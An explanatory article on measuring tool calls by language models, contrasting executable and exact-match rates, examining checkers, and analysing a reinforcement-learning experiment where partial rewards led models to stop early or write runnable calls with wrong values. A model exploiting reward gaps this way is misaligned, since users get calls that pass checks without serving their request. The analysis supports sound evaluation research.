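# Why reinforcement learning can produce tool calls that run but do not match the reference

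## What do the executable rate and the exact-match rate measure?

A tool call, which many developers call function calling, is a structured request from a language model to run a named function with given arguments. A language model by itself only produces text. To let it look up prices, query a database or send an email, developers describe the available functions to it, the model writes a request, and ordinary software carries the request out. Developers first taught models to do this through prompts and through imitation of example calls. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) dates a turn towards reinforcement learning to about 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

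Researchers often score a tool-calling model in two ways. The executable rate is the share of its calls that run without an error. The exact-match rate is the share of its calls whose tool name and argument values all equal those of a reference call, which is the call stored with the task as the correct one (also called the "ground-truth" or "gold" call). The two rates can differ widely. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which about 90% of calls ran and about 52% matched. The meaning of such a gap depends on what each rate measures, which is easiest to see by following one call from start to finish.

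### The path of a single call

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest hotel in Lyon for two adults, 12 to 14 March 2027, under 150 euros. The application has two tools on offer, `search_hotels` and `search_attractions`. Along with the request it sends the model a schema for each tool: its name, a description, its parameters, their types and which of them are required. Let `search_hotels` require a city, two dates and a number of adults, and let the price limit and the sorting order be optional. The reference call is then:

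```
{"name": "search_hotels",
 "arguments": {"city": "Lyon",
               "checkin": "2027-03-12",
               "checkout": "2027-03-14",
               "adults": 2,
               "max_price": 150,
               "sort": "price"}}
```

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request together with the tools, receives a tool call, executes code with the call's arguments, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or more calls. The model writes the call but never runs it, and the call can fail at several points between the model's text and the result.

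First, a parser has to find the call in the text. Cheng and colleagues instructed their models to write each call as a JSON object (the notation above, a standard way of writing named values) between an opening and a closing marker. If a brace is missing, or the model describes the search in a sentence instead of writing the object, the parser finds no usable call. Formats differ between model families, so *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists a separate parser for each model it tests. The wrong parser could miss a well-formed call.

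The schema check comes next. It tests whether a tool with the given name exists and whether the required arguments are present and have the right types. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, gives the example of a tool that fetches alerts for a US state. The tool accepts at most two characters for the state, so a call with "California" fails before the tool's own code starts. *RGFC* (2026) scores the tool's name and the required parameters separately. For the name, a call gets −1 if it names no function, 0 if it names one that is not on the register, and 1 if it names one that is.

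Developers can also prevent schema errors. OpenAI's strict mode makes a model's calls follow the schema, provided that developers mark every parameter as required and allow the value null for those that are really optional. A model that has no sorting order to give then writes `"sort": null` instead of leaving the argument out. Strict mode doesn't check whether the values are correct, so a call can still contain the wrong month.

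A call that fits the schema can still fail when the tool runs. A schema can require two dates, but it will not usually catch a checkout date before the checkin date or a hotel ID that does not exist. Cheng and colleagues give both kinds of error as examples of those that appear only during execution. What counts as an error also depends on the environment. One hotel service may treat "no rooms found" as an ordinary answer, while the simulated booking service of Cheng and colleagues returned an error for every call absent from its store of recorded responses. The same call can therefore run in one environment and fail in another, so an executable rate can be interpreted only if the environment is known.

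Last, the application returns the outcome to the model as text, which researchers call the observation. This text can include error messages. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* distinguishes tool errors, which appear in the text the model reads, from protocol errors, which never reach the model. An accepted change to the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, reclassified failed schema checks as tool errors so that a model can correct the argument and try again.

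No stage on this path compares the call with what the user wanted. If the user asks for March and the model writes April, the parser still finds a call, the dates are real and in the right order, and the service has hotels in April and returns a list.

### What reinforcement learning does with a score

In supervised training, developers show a model example calls and adjust it to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reinforcement learning instead scores what the model produces, so it needs no examples to copy. The model attempts the task, choosing each token with some randomness. This attempt, called a rollout, may contain several calls with observations in between. A program then gives the rollout a number, called the reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less so. The reward can be any number a program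 can calculate, such as 1 if every call ran, 1 if every call matched its reference, or a weighted mixture of the two.

A raw reward is hard to use by itself, because tasks differ in difficulty. A score of 0.5 may be excellent on one request and poor on another. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their work on the DeepSeekMath models, deals with this by sampling several rollouts for the same prompt and comparing them with each other. In its original form, each rollout gets an "advantage":

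advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage. Cheng and colleagues used groups of sixteen rollouts. If four of the sixteen attempts at the Lyon request earn a reward of 1 and twelve earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all sixteen earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

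The method computes a rollout's advantage from rewards alone, so two rollouts with the same reward get the same advantage, however different their tool calls are.

Many training set-ups add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which measures how far the model's probability distribution has moved from that of the model training started from. It is the average, over text the current model produces, of the logarithm of the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model. Training subtracts this number, times a small coefficient, from the quantity it maximises, to stop the model from adopting odd behaviour that earns reward. Cheng and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001, their software's default, and found that it made no significant difference to performance. Papers often call the starting model the "reference model", but it is unrelated to the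 reference call. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, whether or not that behaviour matches the reference call.

### Ways of comparing a call with its reference

The crudest comparison checks whether the two calls are identical as text. A call fails if it has an extra space after a colon or lists `checkin` and `city` in a different order from the reference. Neither difference affects the tool, so hardly anyone would want this test for its own sake.

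A more sensible check parses both calls and compares the resulting JSON dictionaries, which contain the argument names and their values. The order of the arguments and the spacing between them don't matter, but any other difference counts as a mismatch, including a value worded differently or an optional argument that appears in only one of the calls. Cheng and colleagues apply this standard, requiring the same function name and the same value for every parameter. From here on, "exact match" has this meaning.

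*RGFC* uses "exact match" differently. Its Argument Value Exact Match measure looks for the argument values in the user's request and doesn't use a reference call. Numbers must appear in the request in digits, so the correct `"adults": 2` would fail if the user wrote "two adults".

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced a comparison of syntax trees in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, which has become the standard benchmark in the field. A syntax tree is the structure a compiler builds from program code. It leaves out punctuation and whitespace and, for a tool call, keeps the function name, argument names, types and values (*Reasoning through Exploration*, 2025). BFCL stores a list of acceptable values for each argument. If the task's writer listed only "Lyon" for `city`, then "Lyon, France" fails, so the test's leniency depends on how much variation the writer foresaw.

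The tree comparison can reject a call because of list order or an omitted default value. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) examined calls that BFCL's checker had rejected and found that the checker compares lists element by element, so a book search with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery" fails if the reference has them in the opposite order. In another case, the reference contained `page=0`, and a call without `page` was marked wrong even though the tool's description gave 0 as the default.

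They then wrote a checker that tolerates such differences and ran both checkers on the same outputs of one model, GPT-5.3-chat, for 155,611 tasks from five datasets. The model's accuracy was 35% under BFCL's checker and 86% under theirs. The new checker accepted 79,446 calls that the old one rejected, and rejected 470 that the old one accepted. Much of the gap arose because BFCL's checker was used outside the setting it was built for, since on BFCL's own single-turn tasks the two checkers gave 84% and 87%. Some of it came from a defect in BFCL's checker, which has no entry for JSON's "object" type and aborts when it encounters one, even if the model's call is byte-for-byte identical to the reference. Still, a fifty-point difference on identical outputs is a good reason to ask which checker produced any match rate.

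A result match runs both the model's call and the reference call and compares their outputs, so differences in wording don't matter as long as the tool treats the two wordings alike. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of call sequences in which later calls use the output of earlier ones, reports both exact-match and result-match scores. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, reproduced the whole reference sequence on 28% of tasks, but its calls ran and led to exactly the right final answer on 60%. On at least 32% of tasks, then, it reached the right answer through a sequence that differed from the reference.

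Result matching also has weaknesses. It needs a tool that returns the same thing each time, which a search of live hotel prices does not. It can also pass a wrong call by luck. If Lyon has no rooms under 150 euros in either March or April, a search for the wrong month returns the same empty list as the correct search. BFCL has reported an "executable accuracy", which *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (2025) describes as running the generated calls and comparing the results with the expected ones. Despite its name, this is a result match, which is a much harder test than the executable rate.

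For tools that change something, such as files in a folder or reservations in a database, a state match compares the environment after the model's calls with the state the reference calls would leave. In principle, it doesn't matter which calls produced that state. A search changes nothing, so on the Lyon request a pure state match would pass a search for the wrong month, or no search at all. BFCL's multi-turn tasks avoid this by checking the responses as well as the state, and a task counts as solved only if both checks succeed after every turn. A scorer can still penalize a model for the calls it made, even when the result is right. *Forethought* (2026) describes a model that posted a tweet with the right file names and hashtag, but the scorer flagged its run as divergent because it included an extra call that only read a status.

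A last option is to have a second language model judge whether two calls are equivalent. The judge in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) accepts "NYC" for "New York", since both would return the same restaurants. The judge in *PluginEval* (2026) is more constrained. It may use the user's request to interpret the reference call, but not to add requirements or override the call. Agarwal and colleagues tried a judge and abandoned it because it was expensive, its verdicts varied, and it often passed calls with a subtly wrong value, the error that matters most here.

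### Seven answers to the Lyon request

The seven candidate calls in the table show how these tests can give different results. We assume that the hotel service treats "Lyon, France" as the same city as "Lyon" and requires a whole number for `adults`.

| Candidate | Parses | Fits schema | Runs | Matches exactly | Serves the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same arguments in another order | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
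| B: `city` is "Lyon, France" | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C: `sort` omitted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, if the service lists the cheapest first by default |
| D: `max_price` omitted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, if the cheapest hotel costs under 150 euros |
| E: 12 to 14 April instead of March | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| F: `search_attractions` with the city only | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
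| G: `adults` is "two" | yes | no | no | no | no, until the model corrects it |

B is an equivalent call, meaning that it is written differently from the reference but returns the same result. C is also equivalent if the service sorts by price by default. If the service lists popular hotels first, the cheapest one may be on a later page of results, where the model might never look. D returns a longer list than the reference, so it fails a strict result match. If any hotel under 150 euros exists, both lists start with the same hotel, and D is a valid alternative, meaning a call that returns a different result but still does what the user asked. If none exists, the reference returns an empty list while D returns hotels over the limit, and the model has to notice that they are too expensive.

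Six of the seven calls run, so the executable rate is 86%. One matches the reference, so the exact-match rate is 14%. That call is one of the six that run, so the conditional match rate is 17%. The calls are hand-picked, so these percentages describe only this set, but the five that run without matching illustrate what can account for the gap between the executable and exact-match rates. They include a call with a harmless difference in the spelling of a city and a search for things to do in Lyon, both of which count as zero in the exact-match rate.

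All three rates divide by the number of calls the model makes. Some published figures use a different denominator, such as the "call accuracy" of Cheng and colleagues, which divides the number of matched calls by the number of reference calls. The choice matters when a task needs more than one call. Suppose a task has three reference calls, and a model makes the first one correctly and then stops. Its score is 100% with its own calls as the denominator and 33% with the reference calls. If it makes all three correctly and adds two useless ones, the scores are 60% and 100%, respectively.

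A correct call almost always runs. A call that matches a working reference call should also run if the environment behaves the same way each time. But pipelines can produce exceptions. Basu and colleagues found that xLAM-8x22b reproduced the full reference sequence on 17% of tasks but reached the right answer on only 6%, presumably because the matching code and the executing code handled its output differently. A task can also succeed despite a failed call. When Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, between 12% and 45% of each model's correct turns included a recovery from at least one failed call.

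But running is far from sufficient for matching the reference. Candidate E runs and returns a list of hotels in Lyon for two adults, cheapest first and all within the price limit, but for April, which is the wrong month. Candidate G at least produces an error message, which the model can read and act on.

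## What happened in the experiment where about 90% of calls ran and about 52% matched?

Cheng and colleagues trained a model to handle travel requests that need several calls in the right order, such as looking up a city's identifier and then searching for hotels with it. Their reward had two halves. To test whether the model needed both, they trained it once on the full reward and once on each half alone. When they used only the half that scores the choice and order of functions, about 90% of calls ran but about 52% matched the reference.

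### A booking service made of stored responses

Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and a live booking service is slow and gives different answers from day to day. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded more than 100,000 real responses from Booking.com, covering 40 functions for hotels, flights, car rentals, attractions and taxis. During training, the model's calls went to this cache of recorded responses instead of to Booking.com.

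To choose which calls to record, the researchers first wrote more than 100 workflow templates. Each template lists the functions for one kind of task and specifies which outputs become inputs to later calls. In the car-rental template, the first call looks up a location, the second uses its latitude and longitude to search for cars, and the third uses a vehicle ID and a search key from the second to fetch rental packages. The researchers ran whole workflows against the live service so that the cache would hold the later responses in a chain as well as the first one.

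A call to the cache can end in three ways. Eight validators first check such things as date formats, coordinate ranges and values that must come from a fixed list. If a check fails, the model gets an error message modelled on the real service's. If the call passes, the software turns the function name and arguments into a hash, a short code that is always the same for identical inputs. If the cache has a response under that code, the model receives it. Otherwise it receives the error "No results found", so it can't tell a search that found nothing from one that nobody recorded.

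Two calls that differ by a single character have unrelated hashes, so small differences in wording matter. In one case study, a user asks for anime activities in Tokyo with tickets after noon on 17 November or, if there are none, in Osaka three days later. The reference call looks up the location with the query "Anime, Tokyo". The untrained model wrote "Tokyo anime", the search failed, and the model completed none of the task. After training on the test queries with the full reward, it wrote "Anime, Tokyo" and completed the whole task.

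Cheng and colleagues describe this as learning the correct parameter format through execution feedback, which is accurate for their environment. But the model learned, at least in part, to reproduce the exact text of a stored entry. Nothing in the user's request suggests the comma, and a live search engine might well return the same attractions for both wordings.

The test requests came from *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 travel tasks. Reference solutions average 5.07 calls over 3.26 steps, because a model can make some calls in parallel. Annotators tried to leave only one correct path through each task. They chose the shortest sequence of calls, removed functions with overlapping uses, and deleted results that would have made a later argument ambiguous. For example, if a search for New York returned several location IDs, they kept one.

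Zhong and colleagues' evaluator accepts a call if it matches the reference exactly, if its result matches the reference result, or if GPT-4o judges it equivalent to the reference. Cheng and colleagues use only exact match, so some of the mismatches they report may be calls that the benchmark's own evaluator would have accepted.

### The two rewards

The simplest reward for this kind of task would be 1 if every call is right and 0 otherwise, but that gives the model very little to learn from. If a model gets each call right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it gets five in a row right only 17% of the time. A score of 0 also doesn't distinguish an attempt that failed at the first call from one that failed at the last. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave partial credit in two ways.

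The first reward, R_atomic, scores the individual calls. Half of it compares each call with the reference, using what they call abstract syntax tree (AST) validation:

R_AST = ⅓ × (name correct) + ⅓ × (structure score) + ⅓ × (all values equal)

The name and value terms are either 1 or 0. The structure score is the share of the reference call's parameters that appear in the model's call with the right type. The other half, R_sem, is 1 if the call executes successfully and 0 if it doesn't, whatever data it returns. The reward is the average over the K calls the model made:

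R_atomic = (1/K) × Σ (R_AST + R_sem) ÷ 2

The second reward, R_orch ("orch" for orchestration), scores the sequence:

R_orch = (1/T) × Σᵢ mᵢ × Πⱼ bⱼᵢ

Here T is the number of reference calls, and mᵢ is 1 if the model called the function in reference call i at any point. The product covers every earlier reference call j whose output call i needs. For each, bⱼᵢ is 1 if the model called j's function before i's and 0 otherwise, so one missing or late prerequisite cancels the credit for call i. Cheng and colleagues deliberately left argument values out of the formula because R_atomic already covers them and they wanted the two parts of the reward to carry separate signals. The full reward is the unweighted average of the two parts.

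In another of their case studies, a user wants two top-rated activities and two well-reviewed hotels in Montreal for 20 to 23 November. The reference has four calls: a location lookup and a search for hotels, and the same pair for attractions. The table applies the formulas to four possible attempts.

| Attempt | R_atomic | R_orch | Full reward | Matches per call made | Matches per reference call |
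|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel lookup only, correct | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 100% | 25% |
| Both hotel calls correct, no attractions | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100% | 50% |
| All four functions, but both searches have wrong values and return errors | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 50% | 50% |
| All four calls correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The untrained model stopped after the hotel search, as in the second row. R_atomic gives full marks to that attempt, which completes only half the request. R_orch gives full marks to the attempt in the third row, where the user gets neither hotels nor activities.

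### Three rewards on a hundred queries

Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. They trained and tested it on the same 100 queries from ComplexFuncBench, which they call the oracle setting. This setup shows whether a reward can teach the tasks at all, but not how well the model handles new requests.

The paper reports both call accuracy and turn accuracy. Call accuracy is the share of reference calls that the model matched. Turn accuracy is the number of turns the model completes in a row from the start, as a share of all turns in the reference solutions. A turn is one call or several parallel calls, and a model that fails the first turn gets no credit for any later ones.

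| Reward used in training | Turn accuracy | Call accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 37.5% | – |
| R_atomic only | 32.2% | 15.3% |
| R_orch only | 37.5% | 37.6% |
| Both | 52.1% | 49.5% |

Training with the full reward raised turn accuracy by 14.6 points. Training with R_orch alone left it unchanged, and training with R_atomic alone made the model worse than it was before training.

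The R_atomic model matched only 15.3% of the reference calls in the test, which seems odd at first because it looked nearly perfect during training. Its R_atomic score rose to about 0.97 during training, when it also had the highest share of calls matching the reference among the three models.

The two scores most likely differ because they use different denominators. R_atomic averages over the calls a model makes, while call accuracy divides by the calls the task requires. A call with a wrong value can earn at most 5/6 under R_atomic, so an average of 0.97 is possible only if at least 82% of the calls made are exact matches. If the same model matched only 15.3% of the required calls, it must have made fewer than one call for every five in the reference. ComplexFuncBench tasks need about five calls on average, so the model would make roughly one correct call per task and then stop.

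R_atomic gives the model an incentive to stop after the first call, because once that call has earned full marks, a second one can't raise the average and may lower it. The drop in this model's R_orch score to about 0.35 is also consistent with stopping early, which would leave most of the reference functions uncalled. Cheng and colleagues call the outcome "orchestration collapse" and describe it as a loss of the ability to coordinate sequences. The explanation based on denominators is an inference from their formulas, and it assumes that the training curves and the test scores describe the same behaviour.

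### The run with the gap

When Cheng and colleagues trained on R_orch alone, the R_orch score approached 1.0, so the model was calling nearly all the required functions in a valid order. Its R_atomic score fell to about 0.55. In this run, about 90% of calls ran and about 52% matched the reference. Assuming every matching call ran, about 42% of the calls that ran did not match the reference.

In this run, the model was rewarded only for function names and their order, through R_orch. Cheng and colleagues had switched off R_atomic, which included the reward for successful execution. A call that returned an error therefore got the same reward as one that succeeded, so a reward for execution does not explain why the model learned to make calls that run. R_orch also has no term for argument values. If one attempt searched for hotels in March and another made the same sequence of calls for April,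 they got the same score. The next section explains why the values can then drift.

None of the three runs rewarded execution alone. R_atomic combines it with a comparison against the reference, including the exact values. So the experiment doesn't test whether rewarding only executability produces a gap between calls that run and calls that match.

We can guess from the scores what the mismatched calls looked like. Under R_orch alone, the average R_AST was about 0.82. The 52% of calls that matched contribute 0.52 to that average, which leaves 0.30 for the other 48%, or about 0.63 per call. A call with the right function, all the right parameters and the right types, but a wrong value, scores 0.67. So nearly all the mismatched calls must have been of this kind or have contained an extra argument, which doesn't lower the structure score, and few can have called the wrong function.

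A reward that covers names but not values would be expected to produce this result, though the calculation can't separate harmless differences from harmful ones. For example, "Tokyo anime" and a hotel search for the wrong month both score 0.67. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce "different but executable calls rather than the correct ones". Because they define a correct call so strictly, the claim that the calls were different but executable is better supported than the claim that they were incorrect.

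### Did 90% of the calls really run?

The word "executable" is also a problem, because the paper reports two figures that are both supposed to measure whether this model's calls run, and one is twice the other. Cheng and colleagues report that about 90% of the calls executed without errors. But when they split R_atomic into its two parts elsewhere in the paper, they report that the execution part, R_sem, fell to about 0.45 under R_orch alone. They conclude that the model was writing calls with valid parameter names but invalid values, which then failed when executed.

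The R_atomic score is some evidence that the 90% counts something other than what the reward counted as successful execution. R_atomic is the average of R_AST and R_sem, so an R_AST of 0.82 and an execution score of 0.90 would give 0.86, but the reported value is about 0.55. An execution score of 0.45 would give 0.64, which is much closer but still too high.

One possible reason is that the reward treated "No results found" as a failure, while the executable rate treated it as an ordinary answer and counted only errors from the validators. In that case, about 90% of calls would have passed the validators, and about 45% would have found a stored response. This is conjecture, but the design of the cache makes it plausible. To get a stored response without matching the reference, a call must be identical to some other call that Cheng and colleagues recorded. That could easily happen with the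 lookup of a well-known city, but it should be much rarer for a hotel search with particular dates, a location ID and a set of filters. It would be surprising if 38% of all calls had found a stored response this way.

Researchers count such cases differently. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set-up in which models call live tools instead of a cache. To check their training conversations, the researchers replay them and count schema errors and execution errors, but not empty results.

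The figures may also simply come from different points in training, or one may be an average over calls and the other over attempts. The paper's text isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but Cheng and colleagues have released their code, and the lines that mark a call as executable should resolve the question.

The meaning of the gap depends on how many calls returned real data. If 90% did, most of the calls that didn't match were working searches for the wrong things. If only 45% did, fewer calls ran than matched, and the gap was between calls that passed a format check and calls that matched the reference. But fewer calls can't run than match if every matching call runs, so in that case the figures must be rough or come from different samples. A real booking service returns a plausible list for the search for Lyon hotels in April, but the service in this experiment would probably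 have returned "No results found".

### Calls made and calls required

The model trained on R_orch matched the reference in about 52% of its calls, but its call accuracy in the test was 37.6%. The gap can arise because the first figure is a share of the calls the model made, while the second is a share of the calls in the reference. If both figures describe the same behaviour, the model made about 72 calls for every 100 in the reference.

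The model seems, from these numbers, to have made too few calls, which is unexpected. Abdelaziz and colleagues argue that rewards of this type, which measure how much of the reference sequence a model covers, encourage too many calls, because each extra call is another chance to cover a step and carries no penalty. R_orch has that weakness. It also isn't obvious how a model could skip a quarter of the calls and still have an R_orch score near 1.0.

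The formula for R_orch may let one call count more than once. Cheng and colleagues pair each reference call with the first call in the attempt that has the right function name, and their definition allows two reference calls to share the same partner. Zhong and colleagues give an example of a trip from Sydney to Melbourne in which the reference begins by looking up both cities with the same function. Read literally, R_orch would give a model credit for both lookups even if it looked up only Sydney. The score of 0.35 for the model trained on R_atomic also suggests that calls were counted more than once. If that model made fewer than one call for every five in the reference, and each call could count only once, its R_orch score could not have exceeded 0.2. The released code may pair calls more carefully than the formula does, in which case the differences must have another cause, such as the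 way the test handles a model's errors.

In the run with R_atomic alone, turn accuracy was 32.2%, more than twice the call accuracy of 15.3%. If a turn is complete only when every call in it matches exactly, each completed turn contains at least one matched call, so these scores are possible only if the reference solutions average at least 2.1 calls per turn. But the average across ComplexFuncBench is about 1.6, and even the tasks that span several domains average only 1.7. Either the 100 queries were unusual or a turn could count as complete under a looser test than exact match.

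### How far the figures reach

These results come from one travel site and, for the comparison of rewards, one model. Abdelaziz and colleagues single out the use of one domain with cached responses as a limitation, and note that a static cache can't reproduce failures that depend on earlier actions, such as a payment that fails because the account is empty. The figures 90%, 52%, 0.82 and 0.45 are approximate readings from training curves, so small differences between them mean little.

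The curves may not come from the 100-query setting. Cheng and colleagues describe a moderate gap between training and validation scores for the model with the full reward, which they attribute to overfitting. That would be strange if both sets contained the same queries. The calculations above that combine the curves with test scores are reliable only if both come from the same setting.

Cheng and colleagues tested the full reward on unfamiliar queries. They sampled sequences of calls from the cache and had a language model write a request for each, telling it to include the argument values word for word. Training on three of these requests per template raised Qwen3-8B's turn accuracy on all 1,000 ComplexFuncBench tasks from 34.4% to 36.4%. Training on ten per template instead lowered it to 30.2%. Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker model, improved more with three requests per template, from 13.4% to 25.8%.

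The better Qwen3-8B model also improved on BFCL tasks unrelated to travel, with web search accuracy rising from 3.5% to 10.5%. So training with the full reward can improve a model's use of other tools, although the 14.6-point gain in the oracle setting doesn't reliably predict by how much. All of these tests used models trained with both halves of the reward, so they don't show whether a model trained on R_orch alone would have the same gap between calls that run and calls that match on new requests.

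## Why does training not pull the model towards the reference call?

Reinforcement learning makes an attempt more probable if it scored better than the alternatives. If a search for hotels in March and a search for hotels in April both earn a reward of 1, training does not favor March, even if the reference call uses March. A reward for running without error therefore gives the reference call no advantage over any other call that runs. More generally, a reward does not pull the model towards the reference on any property it leaves out, such as the argument values in the run where about 90% of calls ran and about 52% matched the reference.

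*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states this in general form for rewards of 0 or 1. Any model that produces only rewarded outputs gets the maximum mean reward, whether it always writes the same one or spreads its attempts evenly over all of them.

Some researchers deliberately avoid rewarding a match with the reference. The tool-calling reward in *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives full marks to every sequence of calls that passes its checks and reaches the right answer, so that a valid sequence is not penalized for differing from the reference.

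Calls that run earn equal rewards, so nothing pulls the model towards the reference call. The training method determines which calls it learns to write instead, as an example with three possible calls shows. Suppose that, given the Lyon request, a model writes the reference call 20% of the time, the April search 30% of the time, and a call that fails 50% of the time. A call earns 1 if it runs and 0 if it fails. The executable rate therefore starts at 50%, the exact-match rate at 20% and the conditional match rate at 40%.

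### With a KL penalty, the running calls keep their proportions

With a KL penalty, training maximises the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β is the penalty's coefficient:

Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p(y) is the new probability of call y, p₀(y) its starting probability and R(y) its reward. To find the best distribution, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability, ε, from call 2 to call 1. The mean reward changes by ε(R₁ − R₂). The penalty changes by βε times the difference between log(p₁/p₀₁) and log(p₂/p₀₂). At the optimum no such move can help, so the two changes must be equal for every pair of calls. That is possible only if log(p/p₀) − R/β has the same value for all of them, which means that

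new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

Every call that runs has the same reward, so the formula multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, exp(1/β), and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep the ratio they started with, whatever the value of β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short formal proof of this, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The title of another paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, suggests another way to read the formula. The starting model is a prior belief and the reward is evidence, so a reward that favours March and April equally leaves the odds between them unchanged.

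In the example, 99% of calls run when the factor is 99, which corresponds to a β of about 0.22. The three weights become 0.2 × 99 = 19.8, 0.3 × 99 = 29.7 and 0.5, and dividing each by their sum gives 39.6%, 59.4% and 1%.

The executable rate has risen from 50% to 99%, and the exact-match rate from 20% to about 40%. The gap between them has widened from 30 points to about 59, although the model's preference between March and April has not changed. A widening gap is therefore not evidence of drift. The conditional match rate is a better baseline because it stays at 40% here, so any change in it needs an explanation other than the rise in executable calls. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction. It classifies a shift of probability from failed to successful outputs as learning, and uses the term collapse only when the variety among successful outputs shrinks.

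The constant ratio is consistent with the "reinforcement bias" described in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), by which a correct output gains probability in proportion to what it had at the start. In the example, the April search gains more than the reference call, 29 percentage points against 20, but both probabilities grow by the same factor of 1.98, so their ratio does not change.

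The result also holds for GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the corresponding formula for GRPO with a KL penalty and rewards of 0 or 1. The multiplying factor now depends on how many attempts succeed, but it is still the same for every rewarded output. GRPO also weakens the penalty relative to the reward, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. When 99% of attempts run, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so for a given β the penalty is about a tenth as strong as it would be without the division.

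These formulas describe the end point of perfect training. With a coefficient as small as the 0.001 that Cheng and colleagues used, the penalty is weak, and a real run may stop long before it reaches that point. The result then depends as much on the path training takes as on the end point.

### Without a penalty, the likelier call gains

Give each call i a positive weight wᵢ, and let its probability pᵢ be its weight divided by the total weight W. Training adjusts the logarithm of each weight, θᵢ. If θᵢ rises by a tiny amount ε, the call's weight grows by a factor of about 1 + ε and the total by a factor of about 1 + εpᵢ. Write J for the mean reward, which in this example is also the executable rate. The new mean reward is

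(J + εpᵢrᵢ) ÷ (1 + εpᵢ) ≈ J + εpᵢ(rᵢ − J)

where rᵢ is the reward of call i. Raising θᵢ thus improves the mean reward at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − J). Plain policy-gradient training moves each θᵢ in proportion to that rate. The factor pᵢ is there because training learns about a call only when the model writes it, and the model writes the April search more often than the reference call.

The logarithm of p_a/p_b is θ_a − θ_b. For two calls a and b that both earn 1, it follows that

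rate of change of log(p_a/p_b) = (p_a − p_b)(1 − J)

If a is more likely than b, the right-hand side is positive and a becomes even more likely relative to b, which in turn increases the difference p_a − p_b. This happens even though both calls receive the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove the general version in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, where the rate is p_a(r_a − J) − p_b(r_b − J). On a single prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of this process but, on average, not its path.

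Two quantities stay constant during training, so we can calculate the outcome without a simulation. The first is the difference between the inverse weights of the two running calls, 1/w_a − 1/w_b. It is constant because each inverse weight falls at the rate p(1 − J)/w, which equals (1 − J)/W and is the same for both calls. The second is the product of the three weights, which is constant because the rates of change of the three θs add up to J − J = 0. With starting weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the two constants are 5/3 and 0.03. When the failing call's probability has fallen to 1%, the only weights that satisfy both conditions are about 0.475, 2.275 and 0.028, which give the reference call a probability of 17% and the April search 82%.

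| Point in training | Calls that run | Calls that match | Gap in points | Conditional match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 30 | 40% |
| Optimum with KL penalty (β ≈ 0.22) | 99% | 40% | 59 | 40% |
| No penalty, earlier | 85% | 28% | 57 | 33% |
| No penalty, later | 99% | 17% | 82 | 17% |
| No penalty, later still | 99.9% | 7% | 93 | 7% |

Without a penalty, the match rate first rises and then falls. Early on, the two calls that run both gain probability as the failing call loses it. Once the failing call has little probability left, the April search keeps gaining while the reference call declines. The match rate peaks at about 28%, when about 85% of calls run, so someone who stopped training there would see only that the match rate and the share of calls that run had both improved.

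*Not All Entropy Is Equal* proposes a measure that can detect this drift without a reference call. This "effective number of modes" is the exponential of the entropy among successful outputs. It is 2 when two calls are equally likely and 1 when only one of them is left. In the example, it starts at 1.96 and is still 1.96 at the optimum with the penalty. Without the penalty, it has fallen to 1.58 by the time 99% of calls run.

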